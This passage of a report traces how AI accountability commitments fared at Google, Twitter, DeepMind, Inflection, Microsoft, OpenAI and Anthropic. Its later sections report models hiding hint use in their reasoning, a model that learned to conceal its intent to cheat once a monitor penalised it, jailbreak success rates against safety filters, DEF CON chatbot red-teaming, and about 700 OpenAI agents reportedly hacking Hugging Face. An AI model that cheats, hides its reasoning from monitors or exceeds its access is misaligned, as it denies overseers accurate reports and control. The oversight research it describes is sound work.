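From there it spread mostly through documents and tools. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, which had been using them before Mitchell arrived. By then developers could find a card-writing tool, a guidebook and free lessons. Cards also moderately increased model downloads, which gave developers a selfish reason to write them.

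The large AI companies went further and wrote system cards, which cover the risks and safeguards of a whole product. *Policy Cards* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, among the organisations that adopted these documents in their practice or guidance. It also notes that a card describes how a developer trained and tested a model but doesn't set binding rules for its use.

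The content of model cards has also changed. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on the cards, describes how this modest form of documentation became the public case for releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives its purpose as providing information on "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". That statement of purpose does not mention comparing groups of people, which was the original reason for the cards. Google also publishes separate reports on severe dangers, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation.

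### How well companies publish them now

Many model cards say little about what outsiders most need to know. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and test results. Only about 60% named uses to avoid, and about 20% had anything on how to interpret the model's workings. Even a recent card from a large company can lack detail. The limitations section of the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* mentions hallucinations and occasional slowness, and refers readers to the card for an earlier model.

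The broadest measure comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, many of which belong in a model card. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.7. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten their criteria and added companies. But some companies had plainly gone backwards. AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 and did not in 2025. (Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

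The best-documented lapse happened at Google itself. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, with no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out the promises this appeared to break:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the safety tests it had run.
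- It had accepted a G7 code of conduct that October with a similar duty to report publicly.
- In Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to be open about its risk assessments, with an exception for sensitive information, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in them.

Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The card appeared three weeks after the launch and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". The spokesperson said the model was still a "preview" and a fuller report would follow the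 final version. That defence is weak, since the public could already use the preview and Google was making it widely available to American college students.

In August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter to Google, according to Fortune (2025). The lawmakers could embarrass the company but could not penalize it for breaking a voluntary promise. Nothing connects the lapse to Gebru's and Mitchell's departures four years earlier, but it does show that a company can keep a practice and still skip it when a launch is urgent.

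Since January 2026, California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the day they deploy a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. The summary can be part of a model card or system card. A three-week delay in publishing, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably now be illegal in the state.

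In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI was therefore interpreting its rule while applying it, but critics could see this and object because the framework and the report were both public.

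European law requires a related document, a public summary of the data used to train a model. In 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

### Chowdhury's three tests for Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture until November 2020, when she left to found Parity, a start-up that helped companies audit their AI. Two months later Twitter hired her and her team, and she became director of its group for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Parity continued under new leadership.

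She explained the move in a June 2021 interview with Tech Brew, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*. She said she had not been looking for a job, but few companies affected the public as directly as Twitter. Before accepting, she asked to speak to everybody, from the policy staff to the chief technology officer. She judged the company by whether the ethics team could reach senior leaders, whether the company measured success by more than users and revenue, and how it behaved when something went wrong.

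In autumn 2020 Twitter users complained that the company's software for cropping photographs favoured lighter-skinned faces. Executives published a list of what they would do about it, and Chowdhury was impressed that they followed through. Twitter began showing most pictures whole, and her team published an analysis of the old software, along with the code so that others could repeat it. The analysis found a difference of 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people.

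Twitter did well on these tests. They were sensible, but they all measured the attitudes of the people then in charge, and Chowdhury's team had no veto to rely on if those people left. The team used a questionnaire to sort Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk, examined the riskier ones with the engineers, and aimed, in her words, to be "trusted consultants".

### The amplification audit and the bias bounty

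In October 2021 Twitter published a study by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues of the platform's effect on politics, with a commentary by Chowdhury and her colleague Luca Belli. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*. When Twitter began ranking posts by predicted interest in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which put the newest posts first. This unusual experiment gave the researchers a comparison group of nearly two million daily users.

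They compared the two kinds of timeline by measuring the reach of posts that elected legislators in seven countries made in the spring and summer of 2020. A score of 0% meant ranking made no difference, and 100% meant it doubled a party's reach. In every country except Germany, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, the Conservatives scored 167% and the Liberals 43%. Ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States. The researchers found no evidence that ranking helped extreme parties more than moderate ones.

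Because Twitter had assigned users at random, the ranking itself must have caused most of the difference in reach. Twitter admitted that it did not know why, and few companies have volunteered such an awkward and incomplete finding. Conservative politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their followers may have used the site differently.

The team's other experiment was a bias bounty, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2021. Software companies often pay outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter similarly offered prizes of up to $3,500 for demonstrations of harm from its cropping software. Judges scored each entry partly on how serious the harm was and how many people it might affect. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by generating artificial faces, altering them step by step and recording how the software's scores changed. The scores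 tended to rise as a face became younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned or more stereotypically feminine. Another entrant showed that the software favoured Latin over Arabic script. Twitter took little commercial risk because it was already retiring the software, but it did pay outsiders for finding faults that its own analysis had missed.

### After the change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the company eliminated its ethics team within a week, days before it laid off thousands of other employees. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, listed its projects on Twitter and added, "All that is gone." Team members had known Musk intended to cut the team and had rushed out months of research beforehand, but they left work on political bias unfinished.

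The cause is clearer here than in most cases, because the closure followed a change of owner and removed the whole team at once. Hardly anyone was left to answer for it, since Musk had taken Twitter off the stock market and by November it no longer had a working press office. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team a few months later but kept an Office of Responsible AI, so it still had staff responsible for setting the rules.

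In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that ranks its timeline, but outsiders could not use it to repeat the 2021 study because the results also depend on trained models and user data that the company did not release. No comparable audit by the company is publicly known. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

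Google's and Twitter's work fared differently mainly because they required different things from the company. Anyone with a model and some test data can write a model card from a published template, and a company can adopt the form while leaving out anything embarrassing. Twitter's audit required an owner willing to set aside a comparison group for years, let researchers into the records and publish the result. Chowdhury could take her methods with her, but not the company's permission to do such an audit. She later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped bring the bounty format to chatbots at DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to make them produce unwanted responses. Google, OpenAI and the other developers had agreed to supply the models.

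## Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind, Google, Inflection and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman has had far more authority than the ethics leads at Google and Twitter. He co-founded two AI companies, DeepMind and Inflection, and has run Microsoft's AI division since March 2024, so he could make promises as well as advise on them. Two promises at DeepMind failed while he still worked there. Microsoft later hired him and almost everyone else at Inflection, leaving that company's promises to a new chief executive and the few original staff who remained.

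### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and became its head of applied AI, in charge of turning research into products. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership or decisions, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. The founders spent several years trying to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. A board with unknown members and no published findings could not give outsiders the kind of accountability that Bovens describes.

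DeepMind made a more concrete promise about health data, which was never to connect it to Google's accounts or products. Suleyman led DeepMind Health, which built Streams, an app that used patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to warn doctors when a patient's kidneys were at risk. In 2016 DeepMind appointed unpaid independent reviewers who could examine its health work and publish a report each year. In their second report, in June 2018, they urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that its commitments would last.

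Five months later Google announced it would take over the Streams team. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business did not suit a global one, and the reviewers' work ended. Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its word. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. The panel had been a real forum, with access and the freedom to criticise, but its existence depended on the company it was reviewing.

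Only the hospital faced a formal finding. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in the way it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The law made the hospital responsible for the data, so it had to sign an undertaking to change its practices. The regulator did not fine it.

Suleyman was still at DeepMind when the health panel ended, so his departure cannot be the reason. He went on leave in August 2019. TechHQ's sharply critical article *Tech executives responsible for AI ethics* recounts that an outside lawyer investigated allegations that he had bullied staff, and that an email to employees said his management style "fell short" of what the company expected. Suleyman later apologised, saying "I really screwed up."

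Google then made him a vice-president responsible for AI products and AI policy. Little is public about what he decided in that job or whether he could block anything. He left in early 2022 for Greylock Partners, a venture capital firm.

### What Inflection promised at the White House

In March 2022 Suleyman founded Inflection with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan, who became its chief scientist. The company's main product was Pi, a free chatbot that it released in May 2023 and promoted as a coach, confidante and sounding board. Inflection advertised Pi's emotional intelligence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later noted in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that there was no objective test for this quality.

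On 21 July 2023 Suleyman appeared at the White House as Inflection's chief executive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were there too, and all seven companies made the same eight voluntary commitments:

| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking |
| Sharing information | Exchange information on risks with other companies and governments |
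| Security | Protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft |
| Outside reports | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them |
| Marking content | Develop ways to show that AI made a recording or an image |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests |
| Social risks | Research harms such as bias, protect children and empower trust and safety teams |
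| Social benefits | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI |

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking compliance.

The July promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model already released. Inflection's last model before Suleyman left came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests but did not overtake it, so those promises, read literally, may never have applied to anything Inflection released. The government partly closed this gap in September 2023, when eight more companies signed a version that compared each company's new models with its own previous best.

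### How Microsoft hired the staff

Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. The CMA lists a set of linked agreements:

- Microsoft offered jobs to almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a division called Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to go on using it.
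- It made another payment, in return for which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the restrictions on it.
- It agreed that some of the people it had just hired would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

The regulator removed the sums from the published decision. Press reports at the time put the licence and the waiver together at about $650 million.

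Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want to buy all of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or trademark. The team that left wanted to keep building consumer AI and needed more money to do so, while the rest of Inflection would switch to selling AI to businesses. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had struggled to gain or keep users. This suggests the move was made for commercial reasons, and there is no public sign of a dispute over safety.

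In September 2024 the CMA decided that the deal was a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. Under British law, the test is whether one business has taken over at least part of another's activities, and taking on a group of employees with the right knowledge can be enough. The CMA reasoned that models go out of date quickly, so the people who develop them are the core of such a business, and that Microsoft had therefore acquired Inflection's ability to build models and chatbots. It cleared the deal without a deeper investigation because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

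### Who had to keep Inflection's promises

The promises did not legally bind anyone, before or after the deal. Inflection still had a moral responsibility to keep them, because it had made them in its own name and still existed. The CMA treated it as a separate company after the deal. Sean White became chief executive on the day of the announcement, and a new management team followed in May. White's team was now responsible for promises that other people had made when Inflection was a different kind of business.

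Microsoft did not take on Inflection's promises, but it had signed the same voluntary commitments on the same day, so the staff's move weakened accountability less than it might have. The public could expect the same kinds of testing and reporting from Microsoft as from Inflection. If the staff had gone to a company that had not signed, their work would have lost even that protection.

The CMA's reasoning suggests a stricter approach. It looked beyond the companies' legal structure to where the ability to build models had gone. A government could apply the same reasoning to safety commitments by requiring a company that hires most of a rival's developers to adopt the rival's promises. One fair objection is that Microsoft had not taken over Pi and could hardly report on how Inflection ran it. A more workable rule might leave promises about an existing product with its operator and transfer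 those about future models with the team that will build them.

Inflection's investors had better protection than the public. Some employers use noncompete clauses to delay moves to rivals, as Google DeepMind has done in Britain, but Microsoft paid for a waiver. Inflection's shareholders had claims worth settling, while people who had relied on the White House commitments had none. The CMA's job was to protect competition, so it had no reason to ask who would run Inflection's safety tests.

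### How well the companies kept their word

The fullest public check on the commitments came two years after the White House event. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the seven original signatories, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

They first broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had published its safety evaluations. A company got one point on a question if its own public documents, the only sources used, contained enough evidence, and otherwise zero. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

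The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored 0%. Microsoft passed 22 of the 30 questions (73%), which put it fourth. Inflection passed 11 (37%), by far the lowest score among the original seven, whose average was 69%.

Even 11 points slightly overstates how well Inflection kept its commitments. Four of the points came from the commitment to mark AI-made sound and images, which companies could meet by not developing models that produce them. Another point came from joining a consortium run by a US government institute, which all 16 companies had done.

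Only Inflection and Google got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, so Inflection did better than Microsoft on this question. Wang and colleagues gave the point because the two companies had made safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. This part of the White House text came closest to addressing what safety staff can block. By the time the scoring period closed, however, most of Inflection's original employees had been at Microsoft for nine months. The researchers looked for documents published since the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a team that had since left.

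There is little evidence that losing its staff caused Inflection's low total. Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI got the same score, and Microsoft had not hired away their teams. The study has no separate score for Inflection before March 2024, so it cannot show whether the company had got worse. One small clue is that Inflection was the only one of the seven original signatories that did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about their progress on the first anniversary.

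The method also measures disclosure better than conduct. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their word, and some had good reasons to keep security measures secret. On the other hand, the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was also undermining them. Microsoft's 73% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 73% of its promises. The study did find that Microsoft had published too little to show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, shared non-public information with the government, or tested for all the dangers in the White House text.

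Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should be precise, should suit the companies making them, and should let the public check the results.

### What Suleyman has promised at Microsoft

Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI, the title Abhijith (2026) gave him in *Really, really nervous* in late November 2026. The job does not cover all of Microsoft's AI work. By June, Jacob Andreou was leading Copilot, according to Herrera (2026) in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy*.

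Since late 2025 Suleyman's public promises have concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* summarises a blog post in which he announced a team to build a "humanist" version that would remain under human control. A month later, he said in an interview that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. The interview is a weak basis for holding anyone to account, because he did not give a test for when to stop or say who would decide.

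Microsoft's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closer to this. It sets out how the company tracks AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. For each ability, staff work out how it could lead to harm, then use the results to decide what to test. Smaller risks go through the company's general procedures for managing AI. The framework belongs to Microsoft as a whole, so its authority does not depend on Suleyman's position.

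The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, deals with how models themselves should behave. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the main requirements are these:

- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
- It must communicate in ways that people can understand.
- It must treat any violation of the code as a failure, so that it has no reason to break the rules to finish a task.

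The draft also states that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude calls these questions deeply uncertain. Microsoft left other matters open for public comment, including how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, which was a central problem for a chatbot like Pi.

Suleyman compared the code to a constitution and told Reuters that the case for safety had become urgent. In July a group of about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face. Suleyman called this "a warning shot" and wanted the leading companies to coordinate. But Abhijith pointed out in November that Microsoft had not slowed down, even though Suleyman was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

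The code is still a draft. Microsoft asked for comments over six weeks ending in late October, and Suleyman said the company would then use the code to train its models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft was meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is more precise than the White House commitments in one respect, because a tester can order a model to shut down and see whether it complies. But it has a narrower reach than its title suggests, since it describes itself as a code for MAI models, the ones the division builds itself. Microsoft has also put OpenAI's models into many of its products, and the code does not govern how OpenAI trains them.

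The code would probably not bind a successor strongly. It is a company policy, like the remit of DeepMind's health reviewers, and the company can rewrite or withdraw it. Publication would help outsiders notice a change, and models already trained on the code would keep much of the behaviour until someone retrained or replaced them. But a new head of Microsoft AI could still train the next model differently.

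The *Frontier Governance Framework* may be better protected. California's law on frontier AI requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and, if it materially changes the framework, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Microsoft falls under that law, a successor could still weaken the framework but would have to explain the change publicly. The same duty would apply to the code of conduct only if Microsoft made it part of the framework.

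## OpenAI's Superalignment leaders and their move to Anthropic

Unlike Inflection's staff, who joined a larger company, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start their own. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy there. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had each compiled memos on alleged deceptions by Altman, the company's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. On that view, worried researchers should work in the field rather than avoid it.

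Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic could write their own company's promises, but the two people responsible for one of OpenAI's largest safety promises left the company within a year of making it.

### A four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI thought such AI might arrive within the decade. At the time, companies trained chatbots mainly by having people rate the answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they preferred. This method stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

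The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work. To make sure this first AI researcher was safe, the team would:

1. use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and study how a model applies what it learned on tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model;
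3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether the tests caught them.

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Most of Leike's earlier team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In its announcement, OpenAI gave the team no say over product releases, though Sutskever could influence them as chief scientist and a board member.

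The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Its researchers used a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 to label training examples for the far stronger GPT-4. The small model stood in for human supervisors, and GPT-4 for an AI more capable than they are. Many of the labels were wrong, but GPT-4 usually outperformed the small model, reaching a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The result was encouraging, though GPT-4 still performed well below the level it could reach with correct labels.

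### The 20% pledge

OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount".

The Superalignment team never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April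 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, which the company's exit agreements put at risk. They may also have had a grievance, if they belonged to a team that had lost an internal fight over resources. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI had the figures but did not give any in response. The team very likely got far less than 20%, but the exact share is uncertain.

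The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed three possible readings:

| Reading | Share in the first year | Would 1% to 2% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | No |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | No |
| 1% or 2% for three years, and most of the total in the fourth | 1% or 2% | Yes, so far |

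On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for the first three years and still kept its promise in the fourth, but the team lasted ten months.

OpenAI also did not say how much computing power it had secured, or whether this included chips it had ordered but not received. Because the pledge was tied to the July 2023 total, it would shrink as a share of the company's computing power as OpenAI grew. If capacity quadrupled, for example, 20% of the old total would be 5% of the new one.

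OpenAI also didn't make clear who would get the computing power. At the start of the announcement, it promised the computing power to "this effort", right after introducing the new team. Further down, it promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute.

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company replied, and Altman repeated on X on 1 August, that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This was a different promise, because the 2023 announcement described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, while the 2024 version allowed OpenAI to count that existing work towards the 20%. The senators imposed no consequence, and OpenAI still published no figures that would let anyone check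 the claim.

### Two resignations in a week

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other members of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, and told him the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then lost his board seat. He had been able to vote on whether the chief executive kept his job, a power no ethics lead at Google or Twitter had come close to holding, but it did not win him the dispute.

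Sutskever formally left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he had stopped directing the team by late November. They thought he was the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about computing power. Five of them said the team's access to it got worse after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence can explain only part of the shortfall.

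Leike resigned in the same week and explained why on X on 17 May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. In *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Palazzolo summarises his complaint as a lack of resources and say over the company's work, which had pushed him to a "breaking point". Goldman (2024) reported that Leike, in his last post, urged remaining colleagues to change the company's culture themselves. Bakalar gave no public reason for leaving OpenAI two years later, so outsiders know far more about why Leike left.

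OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop", a lot of testing, and less emphasis on theories about models that did not exist yet.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for the reorganization seriously because safety researchers would no longer be isolated from the main research division. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Meta had defended the break-up of its responsible AI team in much the same way six months earlier. The argument is weaker for Superalignment, because a product team needs to know whether its next model is safe to launch,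 but none of its deadlines depend on controlling a superintelligence.

### Where they went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his plan to work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", which is close to his agenda at OpenAI. He appears to have stayed at Anthropic since.

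John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped to launch ChatGPT, took over its alignment work after Leike left. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reports that he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was confident OpenAI would continue to thrive, so there is no sign that he left in protest. He stayed only about six months, and in February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Murati. According to Kahn's sources, she was one of the executives who had refused the Superalignment team's requests.

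Sutskever did not go to Anthropic. In June 2024 he co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence, and he became its chief executive in July 2025.

### What moved with them

Much of the research continued at Anthropic. Leike and Collin Burns, who had both worked on the GPT-2 experiment, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) with other researchers. They had a model, rather than a weaker supervisor, label the examples. The model searched for a set of labels that were consistent with one another, and the researchers then trained it on those. In three tests this worked about as well as training on correct labels.

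Leike and Schulman both co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question, then checked whether a model that used the hint mentioned it in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its reasoning, including Anthropic, which published the result about its own product.

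Leike also contributed to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that check users' requests and a model's answers. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic says it developed such filters to meet its own policy's requirements on chemical and biological weapons. It put those safeguards into use in May 2025, so the research helped the company keep a commitment it had made.

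OpenAI lost many of the people who did this kind of work. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports an estimate that only about 16 of roughly 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, were still there in August. The estimate comes from one critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, but Goldman also names eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

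Bowen Baker, who also worked on the GPT-2 experiment, stayed at OpenAI and continued their work. In 2025 he and colleagues there published findings that are as useful to Anthropic as to OpenAI. They found that one model could catch another cheating at programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. When they penalised the second model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

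Research on controlling advanced AI therefore continued at both companies after the team broke up. The four-year goal and the computing pledge were OpenAI's commitments, and OpenAI no longer had the team it had set up to meet them.

### Should safety researchers gather in one company?

Researchers who share an employer can share ideas, unpublished models and computing power, and an employer that wants their work is more likely to fund it. They may also influence rivals. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy. By early 2026, 11 other companies had such a framework, according to GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since governments were also pressing companies for such policies.

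The first argument against leaving is that researchers lose access to the company's unreleased models and a say in its launch decisions. A researcher at Anthropic can publish a method for OpenAI to use, but can't inspect an unreleased OpenAI model or object at the meeting that decides on its launch. The colleagues who remain are also fewer and easier to ignore. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who were focused on AGI safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized".

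Kokotajlo also warned about groupthink. The views that seem reasonable inside a company depend on what most people there believe and on their incentives, so each company, including Anthropic, tends to conclude that the world would be better off if it won the race. If most of the leading safety researchers worked at Anthropic and shared a mistaken assumption, few experts elsewhere would be able to notice it.

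The effect of the departures depends on how much influence the researchers had before they left. If OpenAI's executives were already refusing most of the Superalignment team's requests, the company's decisions probably changed little when the team's leaders left. But their successors started with even less standing. Other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the debate rested on exaggerated fears. They believed that AGI was still decades away in 2024 and that it therefore hardly mattered which company employed the people worrying about it.

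Concentrating safety researchers at one company probably helps research and harms oversight. Published methods spread easily, as the work at OpenAI and Anthropic shows, but oversight requires someone inside each company with access to the model and enough authority that executives have to listen.

### Anthropic's policy under the same leaders

Anthropic makes it possible to test whether commitments last longer when the people behind them stay. Its founders have remained in charge. Even when the post of Responsible Scaling Officer changed hands in October 2024, it passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Yet the company has repeatedly changed the policy that this officer looks after:

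| Version | Date | Main promise or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause development and release if the required safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency"; test models at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Test every six months, with fewer fixed rules on method; allow weaker safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
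| 2.1 | March 2025 | Add a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drop the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stop requiring the current security standard to cover theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drop the implied promise to pause; add regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine two danger thresholds; give the company's trust more say over outside reviews; limit full risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

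Some early changes corrected rules that had not worked well. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. It then doubled the interval between tests, arguing that rushing made them worse. That argument is reasonable, but the company was also extending a deadline it had missed.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against, the same month it first put that level of safeguards into use. It said the main danger at this level was many users getting around a model's safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the model.

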